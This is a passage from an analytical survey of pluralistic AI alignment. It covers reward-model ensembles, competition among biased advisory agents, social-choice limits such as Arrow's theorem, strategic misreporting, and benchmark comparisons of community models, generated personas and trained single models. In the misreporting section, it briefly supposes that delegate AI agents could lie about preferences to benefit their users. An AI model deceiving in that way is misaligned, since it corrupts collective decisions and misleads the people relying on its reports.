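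On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single deterministic reward model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six. This limit is easier to beat than it sounds, because a deterministic model has to predict that everyone prefers the same answer. When 60% of people prefer answer A, it predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.16, while guessing 50% gives an error of only 0.01. Averaged over a dataset, always guessing 50% beats the deterministic limit whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A Bradley-Terry reward model would have been a much stronger single-model comparison, because the gap between its scores for two answers predicts the percentage of people who prefer each one.

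When each reward model ranked 100 new answers to each of 50 prompts, the rankings were clearly distinct, although less so for Reddit TL;DR. The models were therefore not near-copies of each other, but they still might not resemble any real group.

Halpern and colleagues also ask whether calibration forces developers to include agents with extreme views. They call a reward function an outlier if it disagrees with a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen pair more than β times as often as the best possible reward function does, plus a margin that depends on ε. Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing them worsens calibration by a bounded amount. This theorem is of little use on a dataset as divided as MultiPref. Even the best reward function would disagree with a random rater at least 37% of the time, so with β = 3 the threshold would exceed 100% and nothing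 could count as an outlier. Where the theorem does apply, a developer who removes outliers may be removing a small group with distinctive views, the kind that a max-min rule prioritizes.

The definition doesn't require separate models. One model that takes the number j as an input and answers according to the jth reward function would be just as well calibrated. Halpern and colleagues argue, however, against prompting one model to adopt different perspectives, because this often produces inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

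### Competition between biased agents

Pairwise calibration needs a collection of agents that mirrors the population. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when a user could do well by having several agents to choose from, even if none of them represents anyone well. They also presented the work at NeurIPS as *Alignment via Competition*.

In their model, a user must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y. Several agents know more than she does, but each has its own utility function U_i(a, y), a number for how good each outcome is from that agent's standpoint. The main condition is that the user's utility u lies close to the convex hull of the agents' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Formally, there must be non-negative weights w_i that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

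|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. No single agent has to be close to the user, as long as their biases can offset each other.

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical models sponsored by drug companies. In a two-agent version with invented numbers, a doctor chooses between drug 1 and drug 2. Each drug is right for half of her patients, and the agents can tell which half but she can't. She values the right drug at 0.7 and the wrong one at 0.3. Each agent starts from her values, then adds 0.3 for its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.3 for the rival's.

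| Outcome | Doctor | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1, right | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Drug 1, wrong | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Drug 2, right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Drug 2, wrong | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Agent 1 gets more utility from drug 1 for every patient, even where drug 1 is wrong (0.6 against 0.4), so as the only adviser it would always recommend drug 1. If the doctor follows advice unless she expects to do better by ignoring it, she averages 0.5, the same as guessing. But the average of the two agents' utilities equals hers, so ε is 0.

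Now suppose that both agents fix their rules for giving advice in advance, and the doctor uses whichever rule serves her better. If both always recommend their sponsor's drug and she settles on agent 1, agent 2 averages 0.2. If agent 2 switched to honest advice, she would get 0.7 by using it, so she would switch to agent 2 and raise its average to 0.7. Agent 1 could not win her back with biased advice, because honest advice already gives her the most she can get.

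The general proof follows the same reasoning. A weighted average of the agents' utilities tracks the user's, so if an outcome is bad enough for her, at least one agent would do better by offering the advice of a perfectly aligned agent. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own rule, so the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned agent would have given her, minus 2ε. Collina and colleagues prove related bounds for a user who consults all the agents at once, under further assumptions about how much an aligned agent could teach her.

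In the version where the user picks one agent, the gain comes from the user's ability to switch agents. No step combines the agents' outputs, and all the agents have the same information, so the gain doesn't come from pooling information.

The result fails when all the agents share a bias. If both sponsors profit from drug 1, both agents have the utilities in agent 1's column. Each does best when the doctor always prescribes drug 1, so neither gains by advising her honestly, and she stays at 0.5. In this case, the theorem guarantees her less than she would get by guessing. Adding a hundred more agents with the same bias wouldn't help, because every weighted average of their utilities would also contain it.

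Collina and colleagues show that many imperfect agents will probably satisfy the condition if their utilities differ from the user's by independent errors that average to zero. With ten actions, ten states and an ε of 0.1, about 415 agents would be enough for 95% confidence. The errors of current language models are probably not independent, because developers train the models on overlapping text with similar methods.

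The theorem also assumes that agents reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user knows the agents' rules and draws correct conclusions from their advice. For heterogeneous preferences, the most important assumption is that one user has one utility function. Collina and colleagues suggest an extension in which different users could each get good advice from the same set of agents, but the theorem doesn't apply to residents who want different things from one street plan.

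The experiments mainly test whether suitable weighted averages exist. In one, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 1,000 moral scenarios. Its scores under one prompt represented the user, and its scores under 100 rephrasings of that prompt represented the agents. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single agent. When average human film ratings represented the user, the reduction was about 71%. Equal weights worked poorly, and on films they did worse than the best single agent.

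A third experiment, which is closer to the question of diverse preferences, compared nine language models' answers to US opinion surveys with those of individual respondents. Weighted combinations of the models again matched people more closely than the best single model did. In all three experiments, Collina and colleagues fitted the weights to the user's own answers and checked them on held-out questions. The results are therefore evidence that good weights exist for people whose views are partly known, but they don't show how to find weights for someone whose views are unknown.

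Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game with up to six agents. The user's result never fell below the theoretical bound, and adding a second agent markedly improved the result in most cases.

### The combining step still has to choose

In the selection game, the user decides which agent to follow. When agents have to agree on one answer for everyone, a rule must decide between their proposals, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what any such rule can do. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, each of whom may rank the options in any order. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

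- If every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how voters order X and Y, whatever they think of other options.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the outcome.

The theorem applies whether the voters are people or AI agents. Suppose three agents with equal weight rank the street plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority votes on pairs form a cycle and produce no ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates the second condition, because B's win over A in the invented city depended on C.

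Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a system that sets out all three plans in one response or gives different plans on different occasions, because neither requires a collective ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a method of the second kind, the maximal lottery. Nash learning from human feedback would reach this mix of answers if there were no limit on how far the model could move from its starting point. In the three-agent example, the lottery gives each plan a probability of one third. That suits distributional pluralism, but a city that decides by lottery still ends up with one plan.

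The impossibility also disappears if there are only two options, or if views fit a suitable pattern. For example, majority votes cannot form a circle if every agent has a favourite point on a scale from more car-free streets to fewer, and likes plans less the further they are from it. The agent that ranks the plans C, A, B breaks this pattern by putting B, the middle plan, last. Agents can also avoid the impossibility by reporting how strongly they prefer each plan, but someone then has to decide how one agent's ratings compare with another's. Max-min training faces the same difficulty.

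The conflict between majorities and minorities remains even when Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose one plan is worth 2 to every resident, while another is worth 3.5 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The second plan has the higher average, 2.25 against 2. The survey discusses an alternative called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together. For one resident from each half, the product is 4 under the first plan and 3.5 under the second, so Nash welfare favours the first. Better agents could estimate these values more accurately, but the estimates can't determine whether a city should use the average or Nash welfare.

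### Who gets an agent, and how much it counts

Someone has to decide which agents to create before any rule can combine their answers. If all agents have equal weight, splitting a view between two agents increases its share, as the car-free streets example showed. With two views that start with one agent each, the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This cloning problem is worse under majority voting, because a tie becomes a certain win. Cloning can also be unintentional, for instance if a designer creates separate agents for "environmentalists" and "cyclists" that agree on the question.

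Leaving a group out has the opposite effect, and no choice of weights can repair it. A weighted average of agents' answers always lies in the convex hull of those answers, so it can't include an option to which every agent gives zero probability. If residents split 50/30/20 among three plans, with 20% preferring "no change", and neither of two agents ever recommends "no change", every weighted average of the two gives that plan a probability of 0. Its total variation distance from the residents' views is then at least 0.2. A general model that writes the final summary might add the missing view from its own knowledge, but the minority's representation would then depend on the single model that the group of agents was supposed to improve on.

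Whoever picks the agents and their weights is therefore making a political choice, and changing the formula only shifts that choice to another part of the design. One option is to weight agents by population. If a survey finds that half of residents hold a view, the agents representing it share half the total weight, however many there are. This solves the cloning problem as long as the designer can tell which agents represent the same people. The designer must also decide whose population counts, since a street plan affects commuters and delivery drivers as well as residents. Small groups still get little weight, which is accurate for distributional pluralism but doesn't protect them when there is only one decision to make.

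Sortition selects representatives by lottery, so the designer doesn't choose them. A city could draw residents at random and give each one a delegate agent. Halpern and colleagues' proof that small ensembles suffice relies on the same kind of draw. With 100 delegates, a view held by 20% of residents would typically get between 16% and 24% of the seats. A group that makes up 2% of residents would have no delegate in about 13% of draws. Reserving seats for particular groups would prevent this, but someone would again have to choose the groups.

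Clone-proof voting rules stop a party from gaining by putting forward several near-identical options, but the problem above comes from duplicated voters, so the rules address it less directly than their name suggests. Their protection against duplicated options is also limited. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but copies that differ very slightly can.

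The survey's other remedy, which gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, would penalise agreement if designers applied it to agents. Sixty agents that say nearly the same thing should count sixty times if they represent sixty residents who hold that view, but only once in total if they are personas a designer wrote for one group. The texts could be identical in both cases, so designers can't distinguish them from the text alone. They need a record of which people each agent represents.

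### When it pays to misreport

All of these methods assume that agents, and the people behind them, state their preferences truthfully. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that parties may misreport them to pull the final model towards what they want. Misreporting can easily succeed under the Borda count. The table applies this method to the invented city, where the majority's true ranking is A, B, C and the minority's is B, C, A.

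| What residents report | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are honest | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| The majority reports A, C, B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
| The minority also misreports, as C, B, A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |

If the majority falsely ranks B last, its favourite plan, A, wins. The minority can respond by falsely ranking C first, which benefits it because it prefers C to A. The city then makes no change, which is nobody's first choice and the last choice of 60% of residents. The majority's false ranking works if slightly more than 20% of all residents take part.

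Changing the rule helps only in some cases. Suppose three agents' ideal shares of a street budget for car-free zones are 30%, 50% and 60%, and the system averages their proposals. Honest proposals give about 47%, but the third agent can raise the result to 60%, its ideal, by asking for 100%. If the system uses the median, the result is 50% whether or not the third agent exaggerates. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate when the choice lies on a single scale and each agent prefers outcomes closer to its ideal.

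No such rule exists for choices in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win and chance plays no part, any rule that picks one winner either lets a single voter decide everything or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Drawing one agent at random and following its first choice removes the incentive to misreport, because an agent's report matters only if that agent is drawn. But a view held by 1% of residents would then have a 1% chance of setting policy for the whole city.

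According to Cai and colleagues, researchers have begun to look for workable compromises. Sun and colleagues, and separately Hao and Duan, study truthful reporting in preference-based training and ways of weighting the participants. The same incentives to misreport exist in other designs. A community that supplies the texts for its own model could choose unusually extreme ones if it expects the system to average that model with others. Delegate agents may make the problem worse, because an agent told to get the best result for its user could find a lie that helps its user more easily than most voters could find one for themselves.

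## Benchmark experiments with community models and generated personas

A theorist can write down the preferences of the agents in these theorems, but anyone building a real system needs a source for them. Researchers have mostly tried texts written by a community and personas that a language model generates to represent people who might disagree. They have tested both kinds of agent on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring, and the results conflict.

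### From six comments to one answer

*Modular Pluralism* builds its six community models by further training copies of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on news or Reddit posts sorted by political leaning. The general model that writes the final answer needs no retraining, so the method also works with commercial models that outsiders can't modify.

One worked example is about "taking down 4chan", an anonymous internet forum known for offensive content. All six community models first write a comment. One comment mentions free speech, another the right of a private hosting company to end its service, and another the risk that users would move somewhere more hidden.

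The general model then summarises the comments or picks the one that best fits a requested perspective. If the aim is to match a population, it instead answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time after reading a different comment. Each reading i gives a set of probabilities d_i for the options, and the system averages them using weights w_i that add up to 1:

d = Σ w_i d_i

Suppose the invented city has three communities, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the residents, and the question is whether to expand the car-free streets. The general model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first community's comment, 0.4 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The population-weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59. With equal weights it would be about 0.47, so the weights determine whether the system reports a majority for expansion. The published tests used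 equal weights by default, so they provide little evidence about how well population weights would work.

In this procedure, the 0.9 is the general model's answer after reading one comment, not the communities' own answer. It depends on how strongly the comment affects that model.

### Results on general questions

The developers tested the system with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and five open models from Meta and Google as the general model. For each, they used a version tuned to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, and an untuned version that only continues text. The figures below are for tuned versions unless stated otherwise.

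The experiments compared the system with the plain model, the same model instructed to reflect diverse values, and a setup called a mixture of experts. In that setup, the general model chose one community model and received only that model's comment.

The developers measured value coverage on 3,132 everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values. With ChatGPT, the group's answers covered 29.0% of the values, about 1.5 times as many as the best competitor's. With Llama 3 8B, the group covered 38.8%, against 31.1% for the diversity prompt and 21.3% for the plain model. With Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, the group covered less than the plain model did (15.0% against 16.8%). Five people compared 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers and also found the group's answers more pluralistic than each competitor's, as did GPT-4 on 600 pairs.

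One test of steerable pluralism used OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers broken down by demographic group. A model scores a point when its most probable answer is also the group's most common one. ChatGPT with the community models scored 56.4%, compared with 53.1% for plain ChatGPT and 48.9% for ChatGPT with a prompt. This measure ignores everyone in a group who gave a less common answer.

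The developers suggest that the political content of the community texts explains much of this gain, because across the two main models accuracy rose most for political parties. But with ChatGPT, accuracy rose by 5.5 points over the best competitor for men and women as well as for political parties, even though none of the six collections was divided by sex. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a relevant comment to read, whichever community wrote it.

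GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion polls from many countries, tests distributional pluralism. Plain ChatGPT's average Jensen-Shannon distance from the countries' real answers was 0.435. A prompt reduced it to 0.390, and the community models reduced it to 0.316. Across models, the reduction was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%, as expected given that the texts come mainly from US sources.

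Another test used moral dilemmas and had no human respondents. The developers assumed that people would agree completely on the easy dilemmas and split 50/50 on the hard ones. The system came closer to these targets overall. With Llama 3 8B, the distance from the targets fell from 0.393 to 0.329 on hard dilemmas and rose from 0.012 to 0.024 on easy ones. However, averaging would help on the hard dilemmas even if the comments represented nobody, because the average of several confident, conflicting answers is always less confident.

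### Adding a community, and losing its comments

The design lets developers add a missing community without retraining anything else. To test this, its developers trained cultural models on descriptions of norms from different continents. Adding an Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by an average of 5.2%. Adding an African model reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same, which suggests that the content of the new texts mattered, not just the addition of a seventh agent. The developers didn't train a single model on the same texts, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement requires a separate agent.

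Adding a mixed pool of political and cultural models raised ChatGPT's value coverage from 29.0% to 37.8%, but its answers matched the US surveys less closely. A community model can improve answers to some questions and add noise to others.

Adding a community model to the pool doesn't guarantee that its comments will be reflected in the final response, because the general model can leave them out when it summarizes. The developers counted a comment as reflected if it supported at least one sentence of the final response. Even by this generous standard, only 51.2% of comments were reflected. Comments from models trained on social media were reflected more often (57.7%) than those from models trained on news (44.7%), and there was no significant bias towards the left or right. In the final responses, 33.8% of sentences had no support in any comment, so the general model had added them itself.

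The ethics statement in *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful fringe communities may also want better representation, and that someone could train a community model on hateful social media posts. It says that anyone applying the system should make sure its community models are "not specially engineered for malicious purposes". This leaves the decision to the operator and makes it depend on intent, but a hateful group could sincerely train a model on its own posts. With equal weights, a seventh community would get 14% of the total however few members it had.

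### A retest on health questions

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) retested the system on health, where religion, culture and personal values often divide people. They filtered existing collections, including several from the original tests, for contested health topics such as vaccination and end-of-life care. Their benchmark, also called VITAL, has 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the items and judged about 80% of those to be related to health. Shetty and colleagues kept the six community models and the original scoring method.

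The coverage test has 1,649 situations, with about seven values each. For "Abstain from vaccination", the values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. With ChatGPT, the diversity prompt covered 32.22% of values, the plain model 26.70% and Modular Pluralism 18.06%. With all eight tuned models, the diversity prompt covered more values than Modular Pluralism. When human judges and GPT-4 compared pairs of ChatGPT answers, they also rated the diversity prompt as the strongest competitor to Modular Pluralism.

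The plain model, too, beat Modular Pluralism in 13 of 16 comparisons, though Shetty and colleagues write that it did so in every case. Their table shows that Modular Pluralism did better with the tuned Llama 3 8B, covering 24.51% to the plain model's 18.93%. It also did better with the untuned versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT, where it beat the diversity prompt as well.

Shetty and colleagues' main explanation is that the community models produced too little content about health. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the prompted model's answer mentioned cultural and religious beliefs, but the group's answer didn't. They checked the comments from the six community models and found that none mentioned these beliefs. They also suspect that general models have improved enough to need less help.

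Another of their measurements suggests that much of the loss happens in the summary. Together, the six comments covered 47.84% of the listed values, but the final answers from tuned models covered only 15–25%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the scoring favours longer texts and six comments contain many more sentences than one answer. Shetty and colleagues also attribute the loss to the general model, which they found weighted comments differently depending on their position in the list.

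To improve the system, the researchers replaced the political community models with cultural ones, which raised coverage by less than 3 points. Using a version of Llama 2 specialised in mental health as the general model lowered the group's coverage from about 15% to 12%. The researchers then replaced the community models with prompted agents. GPT-4o chose six roles for each situation from a pool of 60, including a community health worker, a patient and an environmental activist, and an ordinary Mistral-7B wrote all the comments. The six agents' comments covered 44.16% of values, almost as many as the six trained models covered, and ten agents covered 49.37%. On this measure, training on community texts gave only a few points more coverage than prompting the same small model with role descriptions.

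The group did even worse on steerable pluralism. When asked how a given value bears on a health situation, ChatGPT was right 69.8% of the time with a prompt, 65.6% without one, and 47.0% with the community models. One likely reason is that the general model has to base its answer on one of the six comments, even if none of them discusses the value in question.

The distributional results were better. On poll questions, the group came closer to real answers than the plain model for seven of the eight tuned models, and closer than prompting for six. For ChatGPT, the distance from real answers was 0.274 with the community models, 0.352 with prompting and 0.374 for the plain model.

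However, much of this improvement seems to come from undoing a side effect of tuning. Tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option. Averaging over six comments spreads it out again. For ChatGPT, this raised the entropy, which measures the spread, from 0.32 to 1.06, but the untuned version already had an entropy of 0.98 without any community models. In seven of eight cases on polls, the untuned model alone was closer to people's answers than the tuned model with its six communities. A developer who only wants realistic proportions might do better to start from the untuned model.

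### Personas written for each case

If role descriptions work about as well as trained community models, a system could write new roles for every question. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called EthosAgents. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes six contrasting personas for the situation, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a moral comment of about 180 words for each persona, and the general model combines the comments in the same three ways as Modular Pluralism.

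For someone who quits a job for their mental health, the personas include a "Self-Care Advocate" who feels empowered and a "Duty Traditionalist" who feels guilty about leaving colleagues. Neither represents a real person or community, and either may be a stereotype.

On VITAL's coverage test, EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism with all seven general models tested and beat the plain model with five of them. The main results table omits the diversity prompt, which was the strongest competitor in the earlier study, so the table here adds it from Shetty and colleagues' results for tuned models.

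| General model | Plain | Diversity prompt | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.76 | 22.88 | 15.38 | 23.11 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.35 | 33.04 | 14.82 | 22.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.93 | 27.41 | 24.51 | 25.44 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.60 | 40.61 | 22.18 | 30.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.41 | 34.42 | 22.30 | 44.27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.29 | 29.43 | 25.09 | 42.73 |
| ChatGPT | 26.70 | 32.22 | 18.06 | 21.14 |

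*Share of listed values covered, in per cent.*

The comparison is reasonable because Zhong and colleagues copied their other baseline figures directly from the earlier study and used the same situations, scoring model and versions of the general models. EthosAgents beats the diversity prompt with three of the seven models. The win with Llama 2 7B is by only 0.23 points. The win with Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain because the figure is 42.73% in the main table but 25.50% in a second table, and the lower figure would make it a loss. The paper's other tests support the higher figure, but three of its six confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding score in the main table, so the numbers may come from different runs. The only clear and consistent win over prompting is with Qwen2.5 7B, which also wrote the comments.

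The comparison with Modular Pluralism is less evenly matched. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and newer than any of the community models, and Qwen2.5-7B is newer than Mistral-7B. Some of the gain may come from these better models rather than from the use of personas.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of personas, which gives the most direct evidence in these studies of what several agents add. With Qwen2.5 7B as the general model, coverage rose from 32.41% for the plain model to 38.01% with one persona, 40.38% with two, 43.70% with three and 44.27% with six. The first persona accounted for nearly half of the total gain of 11.9 points and already did better than the diversity prompt. The last three personas together added 0.6 points.

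The content of the persona descriptions mattered slightly more than the number of personas. Six personas described only by a name, a core value and a right or duty covered 36.35% of the values, almost 8 percentage points less than six personas described by all six attributes. Adding an ethical framework accounted for most of the difference.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) finds a similar levelling-off from pooling the outputs of different general models on three open-ended writing tasks. Each additional model added fewer human answers that the earlier ones had missed, and the whole pool still covered less than a fixed-size sample of people did.

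Zhong and colleagues write that EthosAgents had the best accuracy on steerable pluralism for nearly every model, but in their detailed results the plain model was more accurate in 11 of 14 comparisons. The higher figures in the paper's text may come from a version in which the much larger DeepSeek-V3 wrote the comments, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

The distributional results are again stronger. With all seven general models, EthosAgents came closer to people's poll answers than the plain model and Modular Pluralism did. With six of the seven, it also came closer than prompting. For ChatGPT, the distance fell to 0.231. On moral dilemmas, EthosAgents beat the plain model but lost to Modular Pluralism every time.

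A later system, *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), did better on coverage by changing a model's internal state instead of its prompt. It starts with a list of 31 values, from Schwartz's "benevolence" and "tradition" to Ubuntu, karma and honour. For each situation, a classifier picks the six most relevant. One model, Llama 3 8B by default, then writes a draft for each value, with a vector added to its internal activations to push the text towards that value. A general model combines the drafts as before.

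VISPA covered between 30.7% and 43.8% of the values on VITAL, depending on the general model. Its main table also leaves out the diversity prompt, but VISPA scored 2 to 13 points higher than the prompt with all seven models. All six drafts came from the same underlying model, with no extra training on community texts. This suggests that a group can cover more values even when its members aren't trained on different communities' texts, although the drafts then represent values on a researcher's list rather than the people who hold them.

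### Why the studies disagree

The original tests and the health retest used the same community models and scoring method, so their coverage figures are roughly comparable. The next table shows the five tuned models with exact figures in both studies.

| General model | Plain, general | Modular Pluralism, general | Plain, health | Modular Pluralism, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
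| Llama 2 13B | 17.1 | 29.4 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.3 | 36.3 | 20.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 26.5 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 22.2 |

*Share of listed values covered, in per cent.*

Apart from Gemma, the plain models scored about the same on health questions as on general ones. Modular Pluralism scored 14 to 18 points lower on health questions with four of the five models. This fits the explanation that news and Reddit posts sorted by politics don't contain enough about health. For example, these texts may help a model answer a question about 4chan but be of little use for one about who should donate a kidney.

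The change of topic probably explains only part of the drop. When Zhong and colleagues reran Modular Pluralism on the original general situations with Llama 2 13B, they got 22.2% coverage instead of the published 29.4%. That 7.2-point difference is about half the size of the drop from general to health questions. Their rerun also scored well below the published results on samples of 1,000 cases for each of the other two aims. Small differences in prompts, settings or software may therefore matter as much as the choice between one model and several.

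The diversity prompt also performed differently in the two studies. In the original tests, it often produced rigid "on one hand, on the other" answers, and it lowered Llama 2 7B's coverage from 16.8% to 13.7%. In the health study, almost the same instruction raised that model's coverage from 20.8% to 22.9%. Llama 2 7B's weights are fixed, so improvements in general models can't explain the change. Shetty and colleagues' explanation could still apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI has updated over time.

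A single model given one sentence of instructions is also a fairly weak baseline. None of these benchmark studies includes a single model trained for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) report in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that a small model trained this way beat a modular system by 19.1% in relative terms.

The automatic scoring adds further uncertainty. The classifier compares each listed value with every sentence of an answer and counts the value as covered if any sentence supports it, so a longer answer has more chances to match. On health questions, ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average with the diversity prompt and 5.2 when summarising the six comments. Per sentence, the group covered 3.5% of the values and the prompted model 2.8%. A limit on length might have changed the ranking, but these figures don't show that the group was better,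 since later sentences tend to repeat earlier points. Length also can't explain every result, because with Llama 3 8B the group's answers were shorter than the plain model's and covered more values.

A summary may also lose points for being concise. Shetty and colleagues point out that if one sentence combines three arguments, the classifier may not recognise any of them. Scores also depend on which classifier is used. The standard one, built for checking facts, gave Modular Pluralism with ChatGPT a coverage of 29.0% in the original tests. A second classifier gave the same system 54.9% and the plain model 24.7%. The group came first under both, but the two classifiers' scores differ so much that it is unwise to treat any of them as the actual share of views in an answer.

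The reference list also favours some systems. The perspectives in the underlying dataset are written as values, rights and duties. According to Fu and colleagues, a model generated them and people then reviewed them. EthosAgents prompts for a core value and a right or duty in every persona, then instructs the comment writer to mention core values and specific rights or duties. An answer in this vocabulary is easier to match to the list than one that makes the same point in everyday language. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting validity alongside coverage, but the studies do not do this.

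The distributional tests on polls avoid most of these problems, because they compare probabilities with real survey answers and response length doesn't matter. The groups also have their most consistent advantage over a plain tuned model on these tests. The tests' main weakness, as seen in the entropy figures, is that a system can come closer to people's answers by being less certain, without learning who believes what.

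Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout. Zheng and colleagues add two slightly newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, but no one seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. Newer models might lose fewer comments when they summarise, which would help the group, but they might also give a wider range of views when prompted alone, which would help the single model.

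## Comparisons with single models given equal training or computation

In the benchmark tests of value coverage, the single models had two disadvantages. They had not been trained to give a range of views, and each wrote one answer while a group wrote six comments and a summary. Some researchers have now trained a single model to give a range of views, and others have compared groups with single models that used the same amount of computation.

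### Training one model to list many views

Fu and colleagues call their training method OP-GRPO. "OP" stands for Overton pluralism, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a formula scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

The formula compares each response with a list of reference views from ValuePrism, the dataset of everyday situations used in the earlier coverage tests. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicate views and had a language model, Qwen3-14B, write new ones for about 3,300 situations that had too few left. The final dataset has about 30,800 situations with at least five views each.

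The trained model first lists perspectives, one sentence each, and then summarises them for the user. A small similarity model compares every listed sentence with every reference view. The procedure then matches them one-to-one. It takes the most similar pair, accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.70, removes both sentences and repeats. It also masks words from the prompt, because shared words such as "car-free streets" make two sentences look alike even when they disagree.

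The coverage reward is worth up to 1.5 points and depends on the share of reference views that have a match. The uniqueness reward is worth up to 0.3 and depends on the share of listed views that don't duplicate each other. Correct formatting earns up to 0.2.

Suppose the reference list for the invented city contains broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. One response lists expansion for cleaner air, expansion for safer roads, and expansion with exemptions. Only one of its first two views can be matched to broad expansion, so coverage is two thirds, which earns 1.2 points. If the similarity model treats those two views as duplicates, uniqueness is also two thirds, which earns 0.1. A second response replaces the road safety argument with the case for no change. It earns 1.5 points for coverage and 0.3 for uniqueness, so training pushes the model towards this response.

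On situations with five reference views, removing one-to-one matching lowered the trained model's score from 54.6 to 39.4. Removing the uniqueness reward hardly changed the score, but the responses kept getting longer during training, presumably because a longer list has more chances of a match.

### How far the 19.1% gain can be trusted

The main test uses 2,000 situations from the same collection. The score is the average probability, in per cent, that a response supports a listed view, according to an automatic classifier. The second column of results comes from OvertonBench, a benchmark based on opinions that people wrote in their own words.

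| System | Main test | OvertonBench, altered scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, diversity prompt | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, diversity prompt | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B, diversity prompt | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, diversity prompt | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular system | 39.2 | 0.389 |

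The modular system follows the design of *Modular Pluralism*, with six community models built on Mistral-7B and a newer general model, Qwen3-14B, that writes the summary. It scored 39.2 and the trained Qwen2.5 3B scored 46.7, which is the claimed 19.1% gain. One call to a model with 3 billion parameters therefore scored higher than six calls to models with 7 billion and one to a model with 14 billion. The trained model's summaries were also shorter, averaging 327 tokens compared with the modular system's 784, so length doesn't explain its higher score.

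The training was far from equal, though. The single model was trained on 12,000 situations from the same collection as the test, after learning the format from 16,000 example responses. The modular system had no such training. Part of what the single model learned was probably the style of the reference list of values, rights and duties. For example, when asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model listed a "Right to privacy" and a "Duty to self-care". The diversity prompt, by contrast, told untrained models to consider historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which fit the reference list less well. The rise from 27.2 to 46.7 therefore reflects both a wider range of views and a closer match to the list's style.

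OvertonBench is a better check because the models were not trained on it. Training improved scores much less on this benchmark, and the trained Qwen2.5 3B scored below the modular system. Llama 3.2 3B, given only a prompt, scored slightly above the modular system. The benchmark has 60 questions, so differences of 0.03 could easily be noise.

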